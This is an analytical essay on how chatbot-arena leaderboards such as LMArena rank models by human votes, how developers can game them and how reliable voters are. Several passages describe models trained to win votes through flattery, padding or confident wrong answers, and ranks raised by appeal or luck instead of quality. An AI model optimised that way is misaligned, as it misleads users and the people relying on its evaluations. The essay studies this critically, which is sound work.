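# Goodhart's law in chatbot arenas: how human voting resists gaming and where it fails

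## How a chatbot arena ranks models, and how a ranking can be gamed

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question or request, two unnamed language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) each write an answer, and the visitor picks the better one. The site calculates a score for every model from many such votes and publishes the scores as a ranked list, or leaderboard. The best-known arena is Arena, at arena.ai, which was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before 2026. Most research on chatbot arenas is about this site.

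People consult the ranking to find out how good the models are for their users. That is the target, and the site uses people's votes for the models' answers as a proxy for it. A better model will usually win more votes, so the proxy is informative. But a developer can also gain votes without improving its model, and a high rank is valuable enough to make this tempting.

### One battle

Suppose a tenant wants a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She opens Arena in Battle mode, the site's blind comparison, and types her request, or prompt, into an empty box. The site's builders preset no prompts because they wanted a varied set that resembled real use (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site draws two models and shows her their letters side by side. She can vote for either one, or press "tie" or "both are bad". If she can't decide, she can keep chatting with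 both models and vote later. Few people seem to do this for long, since the conversations collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns.

After a user votes, the site reveals the models' names. It then draws new models for her next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, so her next vote is also blind. Only blind votes affect the public ranking. Arena's *FAQ* describes two other modes that don't count towards it, one in which the user chooses two models by name and one in which she talks to a single model. Some models in battles appear under code names because developers use the site to test unreleased versions (private testing).

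Chiang and colleagues asked for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten, reasoning that thousands of strangers would never apply one grading scale consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two letters they prefer. But a vote holds very little information. It doesn't show whether the winning letter cited the right housing law or just sounded firm.

### From student project to business

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The Next Web (2026) reported that the site became a company in April 2025, co-founded by Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, a professor there who had advised the project. In mid-2026 Angelopoulos, by then chief executive, reported totals of more than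 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. These are the company's own figures and cover the whole platform, which also ranks models that make images and video.

Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, so some of the firms it ranks are also its customers. Angelopoulos said these sales were running at $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026 (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*).

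Developers care about their rank because other people act on it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists users who choose a model, organisations that buy one, investors who pick among laboratories and researchers who look for promising methods. According to Arena's *How It Works*, Arena also shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them build better models. A laboratory can therefore study what wins votes, which is useful whether it wants a better model or only a better rank.

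### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. (The site began with the Elo system from chess and switched because Bradley-Terry gives better statistical estimates.) Each AI model gets one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

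P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If models A and B are equally strong, each wins half the time. The further A's strength exceeds B's, the closer A's chance of winning gets to 100%. This chance depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change it.

Strengths in this form are small and awkward numbers. Arena puts them on the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If d is A's lead in points, the formula becomes

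P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

One unit of strength in the first formula equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, in the second. If A leads B by 100 points, it should win 64% of their battles. This rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

To find the scores, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. This lets the site compare models that have never met. If A wins 64% of its battles with B, and B wins 64% of its battles with C, the fit places A about 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. It also corrects for the strength of the opposition, which a bare percentage of wins would ignore. (If every pair met equally often, the order would be the same as that of the average win rates, which is the Borda count of voting theory.)

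Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model on Arena won 58% of its battles against the twentieth. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(58/42)) across nineteen places on the list. Leaving ties aside, voters still preferred the twentieth model's answer 42% of the time.

The models' scores have since moved closer together. For the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report of Arena's lists, gave the first model 1526 points and the twentieth 1487. That 39-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 55.6%. The twentieth model led the twenty-eighth by only 5 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.7%.

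With gaps this small, chance matters a good deal. When two models are close to even, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of score. The leader had 4,273 votes that week, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 1.5 percentage points either way and its score to within about 10 points. ITHome's list shows the same margin. Arena's 82 million votes don't reduce this uncertainty much because they are spread over many models and several years. Hays and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands of votes per model, and only tens to hundreds for any given pair.

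A cautious leaderboard would let models share a rank when the data don't show which is better. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking each model at one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lay above its own. By March 2026, as Hays and colleagues note, Arena allowed no ties in its ranks, so even a lead that could easily be luck gave a model a higher rank.

### Goodhart's law

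In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. His point has since become a general rule about measurement. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper is a critical audit of Arena led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models there.

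Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since exam results remain informative although every pupil tries to raise them. A measure that people try to raise tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure, but how far this goes depends on the measure and on how people can raise it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which can occur in an arena.

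- In the regressional form, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for the part of the score that has nothing to do with the target. The model at the top of an arena is probably good, and it has probably been lucky too.
- In the extremal form, a relation that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among ordinary answers the longer ones may well be more helpful, but a model pushed to win as many votes as possible may end up writing three pages where three lines would do.
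- In the causal form, someone changes a feature that merely accompanies the target. If good answers tend to have neat headings, a developer can train a model to add headings to bad ones.
- In the adversarial form, people with aims of their own exploit the measure. A developer's staff could learn to recognise their own model's answers and vote for them every time.

These forms of Goodhart's law can overlap. A developer who adds headings to climb the list is both exploiting the measure and confusing a symptom with a cause. The regressional form is somewhat different because it requires no bad intentions or effort. It occurs whenever a score includes something besides the target and people pay attention to the top of the list.

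### Quality, appeal and noise

A simple model makes it possible to say how much of a lead to believe. Write a model's Arena score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality + appeal + noise

Quality, the target, is how well the model serves its users, expressed in points. Appeal is anything that consistently wins a model votes without making it more useful, such as flattery, padding or a confident tone in a wrong answer. Dishonest votes for a model can also count as appeal, since they have the same effect on the score. Noise is the luck of which users, prompts and opponents a model drew.

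Collecting four times as many votes cuts the noise in a model's rating by about half, but it doesn't correct for users' preference for appealing answers. If users reliably reward flattery, flattery will still raise a model's rating however many votes are collected.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the 17-point gap was due to chance. It was also well within the published margins of error, which were around 20 points each way.

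In most comparisons, nobody knows how much of a model's lead comes from quality and how much from appeal and noise. Suppose, though, that across the models on a list, quality varies as much as the combined effect of appeal and noise, that this combined effect is independent of quality, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If one model leads another by 56 points, the expected difference in quality is 28 points, because quality and everything else account for equal shares of the lead on average. If the votes had depended on quality alone, the leader would have won about 54% of the battles instead of 58%.

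When the two parts vary by different amounts, the normal distribution gives the general result:

expected share of a lead due to quality = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(appeal) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation. The same assumptions also give the chance that the worse of two randomly picked models ranks higher.

| Spread of quality, compared with the spread of appeal and noise together | Expected share of a lead due to quality | Quality part of a 56-point lead | Pairs in the wrong order |
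|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 80% | 45 points | 15% |
| Equal | 50% | 28 points | 25% |
| Half as large | 20% | 11 points | 35% |

Even in the middle row, the list orders three pairs in four correctly, so it is a useful guide, though much less reliable than its precise scores suggest. The table also implies that an arena can become less reliable without anyone gaming it. If the leading laboratories' models converge in quality while appeal and noise vary as much as before, the list moves to a lower row of the table, and the top places depend increasingly on appeal and noise. The narrow gaps of November 2026 are consistent with this, but they could equally mean that the models had become more alike in every respect.

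The model treats quality as one number, although a programmer and a poet may want different things. It also cleanly separates quality from appeal, but people will disagree about where to draw that line. A warm tone may be padding in an answer about taxes but provide most of the value in a conversation with someone who is lonely. The sensible rule is to count as quality whatever users would still value after checking the answer and living with its results, but no arena measures that directly.

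Gaming breaks the independence assumption. A developer can raise a model's score through quality by improving the model, through appeal by training it to please voters, or through luck by entering several versions and keeping the one that scores highest. A developer who cares only about rank will choose whichever method gains the next point with the least effort. The rules of an arena matter mainly because they affect how much effort each method takes, and a good design makes points harder to gain through appeal or luck than through quality.

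### Two kinds of "adversarial" voter

People use "adversarial" for two sorts of voter who have opposite effects on the ranking. By "strategic or adversarial voting", Hays and colleagues mean voting to move a particular model up or down regardless of its answers, for which "vote manipulation" is a clearer name. The other sort, a probing voter, tries to catch the models out and then votes honestly. For example, a chemist might ask about a reaction that popular textbooks get wrong and vote for whichever answer avoids the mistake.

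On an easy prompt, two good models may write equally correct answers, so only appeal and chance decide the vote. A hard prompt can reveal which model is better. Voters who set hard prompts therefore increase the part of the spread in scores that comes from quality, which moves the list up the table, provided they can tell which answer is right. Manipulators add points unrelated to quality. A hard prompt doesn't guarantee an honest vote, since the person who sets it can still vote for an employer's model.

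### The comparison with static benchmarks

The main alternative to an arena is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions marked in a fixed way. Chiang and colleagues built their site partly in response to the weaknesses of such tests. The questions can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. Some tasks, such as writing a letter about a boiler, also have no answer key. An arena largely avoids both problems, because the tenant writes a new request and judges the result herself.

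But a test with an answer key gives no credit for a wrong answer, however appealing the explanation, while voters in an arena may reward one. Human voting makes leaked questions less useful to developers but makes it easier to raise a model's ranking by pleasing voters, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect matters more. Singh and colleagues argue that developers have already begun to fit their models to Arena in ways that do little for general quality.

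The claim to test is that arenas resist gaming better than static benchmarks do, but are not immune to it. Arenas resist gaming better if gaining points through appeal and luck, relative to gaining them through quality, is harder for a developer in an arena than on a static benchmark. They are not immune if developers can still gain some points easily through appeal or luck.

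## Open-ended prompts and what developers can learn from them

Because visitors to an arena write their own prompts, a developer can't simply train its model on the questions, as it can with a leaked static benchmark. It would have to guess both what the tenant with the broken boiler will ask and which of two letters she will prefer. This protection depends on how varied the prompts are. If most visitors typed the same few hundred questions, those questions would amount to an unpublished static benchmark.

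### How many prompts are new

One of Arena's co-founders said in June 2026 that about 80% of the site's daily queries were new. Such a figure depends on what counts as new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* gives a definition and applies it to 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It counts a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Arena chose this cut-off by reading pairs of prompts and judging when the two were effectively the same request.

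About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any previous day. The share was higher at first, when there were few earlier prompts to match, and then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

The duplicates were mostly mundane. About 2.1% of all prompts were a version of "hi" in various languages, and Arena removes these repeats before it calculates the rankings. Other people asked stock questions that earlier models had got wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". These came in waves when a new model appeared, as in the week of 8 August 2024, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Often one user put the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row, which doesn't help developers because they can't retrain a model between battles. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark, so memorising those benchmarks gains a model almost nothing in Arena.

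Singh and colleagues looked for closer matches and still found plenty. They had 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank this collection by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. What matters more to a developer is how many prompts come back later. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, and the figure rose to 9% when the researchers included near-identical wordings. (They used a cut-off of 0.95, but with a different embedding model, so their scale isn't directly comparable with Arena's.)

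As a rough estimate, suppose a developer prepares so well for last month's prompts that its model wins 70% of the battles on the 7% of prompts that recur, and 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 51.4%, a gain of about 10 Arena points. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the repeats are greetings and knowing a prompt doesn't tell the developer which answer will win. Ten points can still move a model several places in a crowded list. By comparison, a developer could prepare for every question on a static test that has leaked.

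### New questions on familiar subjects

Although developers can't memorise the questions in advance, they can learn their distribution, meaning the mix of subjects, languages and kinds of task. Arena may well count a request for a letter about a damp ceiling as a fresh prompt, but a model that has learned to write letters about boilers will manage it easily.

Arena's mix of prompts is unusual. Singh and colleagues describe a user base that leans towards software developers, which would explain a surplus of puzzles and mathematics. They cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time of their audit, so nobody could ask a model to review a long contract.

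The mix of languages also changes, but more slowly than the individual questions. Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese made up 5–7% of prompts in 2023, reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a ranking for Chinese, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer who trained only on prompts from 2023 would have prepared for the wrong mix of languages. Because last month's prompts give a fair idea of what is coming next, a continuing supply of data is more useful than a single large batch.

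### What training on arena data can gain

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues took a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Cohere uses as a base for its Command family. They fine-tuned three copies, or trained them further on sample conversations. Arena battles supplied none of the samples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from a proprietary collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy trained for about 1,300 steps with 128 samples per step, and the researchers did not try to find the best mix or settings.

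They tested these models outside Arena, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers had picked from users' submissions. GPT-4o served as an LLM judge, picking the better answer in place of a person. It compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also gave the three copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge unrelated to Arena. The third column below shows the win rates converted into Arena points with the formula from the previous section, treating GPT-4o's choices as votes.

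| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | Lead over Llama in points | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's widely quoted 112% gain. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of arena data. Singh and colleagues consider their result a low estimate because some companies may have five to ten times as much of this data as the study used. They add that a company could benefit from the conversations without training on them, by using them to decide how much code or Russian to include in its other training data or by generating artificial examples modeled on them.

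Arena replied that the experiment doesn't support any claim about Arena, because ArenaHard is static and involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. That is a good reason to use ArenaHard to compare ordinary models, but a weaker reason to trust a gain that came from training for it. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate sample answers, so the copies may have picked up habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people would. Arena is right that nobody should read 112%, or the 204 points in the table, as a forecast of what a model would gain on the real leaderboard. But the prompts came from Arena's users, so at least some of the gain would probably carry over.

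The small drop in MMLU scores is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues take it as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena and possibly just overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of performance elsewhere. But the copy with the most arena data lost less than the copy with 30%. More importantly, there is little reason to expect practice at writing helpful answers to improve a model's recall of facts in a multiple-choice test. A more informative test would use open-ended requests from people who have never visited Arena. Another useful comparison would be a fourth copy trained on ordinary chatbot conversations from another source. If that copy did equally well on ArenaHard, the advantage would come mostly from conversational data in general rather than from Arena's own prompts.

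### Who receives the prompts

A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers has to rely on public releases or ask Arena for a share of the battles its model took part in. The more battles a developer's models appear in, the more prompts it can collect.

Singh and colleagues estimate from the battle counts that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's received 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The estimates assume about 3 million battles, each sending its prompt to two models, so Google and OpenAI would each have received roughly a million prompts. The companies could have collected this data, but the figures don't show that either company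 trained on it.

Several things gave the large laboratories more battles. They had more models on the site, including unreleased ones in private testing. When Cohere increased its own private entries from one to three for the study, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On the busiest day that the researchers recorded for each company, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. (These daily rates are rough, since the researchers sampled only 100 to 200 battles a day. OpenAI's 34% is 34 battles out of 100.)

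Arena disputed the count, saying that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight ones such as Llama, and that the correct share was 40.9%. But the two open categories in the published paper add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The remaining disagreement is about whether the division is fair. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience, and that any developer may enter as many models as the site has room for. Even if both points are true, the data can still go mostly to companies that already lead.

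The site's rules on publishing data have changed over time. In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, promised to publish 20% of its vote data periodically, with the prompts and answers. Developers could ask to see some of it early. From July 2025, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking, but only a portion of the conversations, and only those whose users had agreed. That month LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations. An outsider can recalculate the scores from the votes alone, but a developer who wants to train a model needs the prompts.

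Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, expressly to help them improve. Arena also says public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with some adjustments. This should have narrowed the gap between developers, but Singh and colleagues' estimates stop in early 2025, so they can't show by how much.

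### How the mix decides the winner

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on coding prompts and 45% of its battles on everything else. If c is the share of coding among all prompts, then

overall win rate = c × 60% + (1 − c) × 45%

The model wins 48% of its battles if coding makes up a fifth of prompts, and 51% if it makes up two fifths. If its rivals all had the same rating, the first result would put the model about 14 rating points below them and the second about 7 points above. The model wins more than half its battles once coding exceeds a third of prompts, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion of its answers has changed.

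No value of c is neutral, because different people ask for different things. Scale Labs, which runs an arena called Showdown, reports that lawyers use models heavily for drafting, while scientists and engineers mainly want problems solved. Doctors ask about treatment, and laypeople ask about fitness or try to diagnose themselves. An arena whose visitors came from a hospital would have a different mix of prompts from one popular with programmers, and quite possibly a different winner.

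The formula also tells a developer where to direct its effort. With coding at two fifths of prompts, winning one more battle in a hundred on code raises the overall win rate by 0.4 percentage points. The same progress on a subject that makes up 2% of prompts adds only 0.02. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when developers follow this incentive for long enough. They gave every simulated model a level of ability in each of several unrelated skills, and every prompt a set of weights for how much it called on each skill. Model i's advantage over model j on a prompt is

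advantage = p · (mᵢ − mⱼ)

where p is the prompt's list of weights and m is a model's list of abilities. The dot means that one multiplies the difference in each skill by its weight and adds up the results. Averaged over all prompts, a small improvement in any skill is worth exactly that skill's average weight.

The researchers then added models one at a time, building each from random improvements so that it took first place under Elo ratings. Over 32 runs, the models' abilities became increasingly concentrated in whichever skills happened to be common among the starting prompts. In a second version, the researchers also added prompts, each time choosing from 64 candidates the one that best separated the existing models. ArenaHard selects its prompts by a similar rule. This made the concentration worse, because the models differed most in the skill they had been competing on, and so the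 prompts that best separated them tested that same skill.

Real skills overlap more than the simulated ones do. A model that gets better at code may also get better at logic, and labs have to satisfy customers as well as rank well on a leaderboard. So the simulation gives a believable direction for the drift but little evidence of its size.

Liu and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models' real responses to the 500 ArenaHard prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, and they warn that a judge may prefer its own writing. They then added copies of prompts on which it had done badly. After they had added 250 copies, a third of the enlarged set, its Elo rank had dropped a long way. The drop doesn't depend on whether the judge was fair, because an average always shifts toward the results on repeated prompts, whether voters repeat them innocently or to skew the ranking.

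One remedy treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts that separate the models and two others pick models to compete on them. It calculates ratings from an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. It selects the equilibrium so that extra copies of a prompt carry no extra weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first under these ratings even with 500 hostile copies in the prompt set.

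Whether that is an improvement depends on why prompts repeat. If one person pastes the same riddle 250 times, the ranking should ignore most of the copies. But if 250 people each need help with the same spreadsheet error, their requests are evidence of what people use models for, and a method that counts them once loses that information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. For a general-purpose ranking, the ordinary average seems the better starting point, as long as readers remember that it reflects the demands of Arena's visitors and not of everyone who uses a chatbot.

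### Improvement and overfitting

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is like getting tomorrow's exam paper, from training on the test task, which is like working through past papers and may well teach the pupil some of the subject. Arena data mostly allows training on the test task. He argues that if the aim is a model that people like, it makes sense to train on as much preference data as possible.

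He sees unfairness only where some developers can do much more of this than others. He proposes that Arena release all its data, so that any extra data a rich laboratory collected would matter less and less. This would help small developers a lot, but users have to consent to publication, and a laboratory with models on the site would still see new prompts before everyone else. It also wouldn't make the ranking more relevant to people outside Arena, because all the developers would be fitting their models to the same visitors, though on equal terms.

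The past-paper comparison fails when the arena's mix of prompts differs from the mix in the model's actual work. The model in the example wins 60% on coding and 45% on the rest, and the developer retrains it to win 65% on coding and 43% on the rest. If coding is two fifths of the arena's prompts but only a fifth of what an office needs, the model's overall win rate rises from 51% to 51.8% in the arena, even with honest votes, but would fall from 48% to 47.4% in the office.

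The same training can be a real improvement for one group of users and overfitting for another. If a developer trains a model to write clearer letters or more reliable code, nearly everyone benefits and the higher score is deserved. Drilling a model on counting the r's in "strawberry" improves only its answer to that question. Most training on arena data probably falls between these cases. Arena's separate rankings for code and for particular languages help somewhat, because readers who know their needs can weight the rankings accordingly.

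## Who votes, and what voters can and cannot judge

If one person judged every answer in an arena, a developer would only need to learn that person's tastes. If the judge liked answers that end with a joke, a model that always ended with one would gain in every battle. With thousands of voters, the same model would please some, irritate others and leave most indifferent, so it would gain only the difference between the first two groups. Most personal quirks don't win over more voters than they put off, so catering to them doesn't work on a crowd.

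A varied crowd also looks for different weaknesses. One voter asks about chemistry and another about Russian grammar, so a developer who fixes the first problem still loses votes over the second. Some subjects reveal the difference between two models better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an older open model from Meta, on small samples of prompts from several subjects, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations, so someone who asked only about films could hardly have told the two models apart.

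### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose models A and B meet in 10,000 battles, and a careful reader would prefer A's answer in 60% of them. If every voter read carefully, A would win by 6,000 votes to 4,000, a lead of 70 rating points. Now suppose 2,000 of the voters don't read carefully.

If those 2,000 people choose at random, they split about evenly. The careful voters split 4,800 to 3,200, so A wins by 5,800 to 4,200 and its lead shrinks to 56 points. With this many votes, chance moves A's share by only about one percentage point either way, which is too little to reverse the order. Even if half of all voters chose at random, A would still win about 5,500 of the 10,000 votes.

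But if the 2,000 careless voters all choose the more confident answer, and B always sounds more confident, A gets 4,800 votes and B gets 5,200. B leads by 14 points, although A gave the better answer in six battles out of ten. As with flattery, collecting more votes wouldn't correct this.

More generally, let w be the share of battles in which careful voters prefer A, and r the share of voters who are careless. Then

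A's share with random errors = (1 − r) × w + r/2

A's share with a common taste for B = (1 − r) × w

The first share stays above one half whenever w does. The second falls below one half once r exceeds 1 − 1/(2w), which is 17% of voters in this example. This threshold is lower when the models are closer. If careful voters preferred A only 55.6% of the time, the win rate implied by the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2026, a taste shared by 10% of voters would be enough to put the models in the wrong order. At 50.7%, the win rate implied by the gap between twentieth and twenty-eighth place, 1.4% would be enough.

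Voters do seem to share some tastes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, cite earlier research in which people rating answers gave too little weight to factual errors and were swayed by how assertive an answer sounded. Length and formatting can also sway many voters in the same direction.

### What is known about Arena's voters

Anyone can vote on Arena, and voters are anonymous, so little is known about them. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models. *LMArena*, Zhang's 2025 profile of the company, lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers. By 2025 the site had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. An audience of that size is probably more mixed than the early one, but it still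 consists of people who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the best public record of how people vote, a log of 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes came from 491,867 identifiers derived from network addresses, an average of fewer than four battles each. Identifiers don't correspond exactly to people, since colleagues may share an address and one person may use several. In battles between models that never changed, the busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. That is more than the 17% needed to reverse the result in the example above, although there is no evidence that these frequent voters have similar preferences.

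Chen and colleagues tested whether voters' standards change by tracking votes on the same pairs of fixed-version models over several months. The share of voters who pressed "both are bad" for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Votes from the same identifiers grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

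The researchers conclude that people had become used to better models. The trend also appeared among easy English prompts, and it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for subject and difficulty. Prompts may still have become harder in ways that the log doesn't show, since it contains no text.

This change hardly affected which model won. When voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about 66.5% of the time in 2024, with no trend over the year. The share had fallen during 2023, when there were fewer votes. A higher standard applies to both answers in a battle, so it largely cancels out, unlike a preference for confident answers, which helps whichever model sounds surer. The higher standard can still affect the scores. If a formula counts "both are bad" as a tie, the same two models will appear closer in strength as more voters choose that option.

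### Careless and arbitrary votes

Arena doesn't pay its voters or check that they have read the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting might matter. They took about 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a portion with random choices. With 10% replaced, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st.

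The order changed here, unlike in the example with random votes, because the experiment had less data. Its models had about 1,700 votes each on average, so chance could shift a model's score by about 17 points, enough to move it several places in a crowded part of the list. One model rose and another fell, as expected from chance. The experiment shows that ranks are fragile when votes are few, but it doesn't show that careless voters favour any particular kind of model. Zhao and colleagues also could not estimate how many real voters are careless, so 10% is an assumption.

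If an arena removed voters who often disagree with everyone else, it would lose many careful voters as well as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates unlimited time to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated the thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement was sometimes below 0 and never exceeded 27, even when one model was much stronger than the other.

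The researchers call votes on such questions arbitrary, but don't think an arena should discard them. If two essays on education are equally good, an even split is the right result. To find careless voters, they suggest ranking the models using all of one person's votes, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models overall. That could work for Arena's regular visitors, but it is much less promising for someone who votes only three or four times.

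### How often voters agree with experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of votes by asking experts to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model without seeing how the public had voted. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

Later studies covered other kinds of answers. *VisionArena* (2024) asked doctoral students to judge answers to questions about images. *BigCodeArena* (2025) gave 470 coding conversations to two programmers with more than five years' experience, who ran the code before voting. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) used animations in which moving dots suggest a human figure, so that anyone can see at a glance which model did better.

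| Study | Material | Voters and experts agreed | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Text answers | 72.8–83.1% | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | Answers about images | 72% | 77% |
| *VisionArena*, with ties | Answers about images | 56% | 59% |
| *BigCodeArena* | Code that voters could run | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* | Animated figures | 84.3–88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |

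The 2024 figures for text are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Voters chose it about 76–81% of the time and experts about 83–89%. Leaving ties aside, two people who chose it that often without reading anything would still agree in 67–75% of battles. The actual agreement was at most about 12 percentage points above this chance level, and in one of the four comparisons it was slightly below. (This is a rough calculation, since counting ties as a separate answer would lower the chance level.)

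*BigCodeArena* provides stronger evidence because it corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Ordinary voters who could run the code agreed with the two experts (0.61 and 0.72) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.67).

The direction of voters' mistakes also matters for a ranking. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap between the public and the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of its battles against Llama-2-13b, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. In Arena points, that is a lead of about 254 from the public and about 370 and 329 from the experts. The mistakes shrank the lead without reversing it, as random errors would. But these models were so far apart that a preference shared by voters and worth 50 points would be invisible in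 the comparison, though it could decide one between today's leading models.

Surge AI reports a far worse result, with its staff disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes they reviewed. In one case, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge concludes that Arena's voters skim for a couple of seconds and reward whatever looks impressive.

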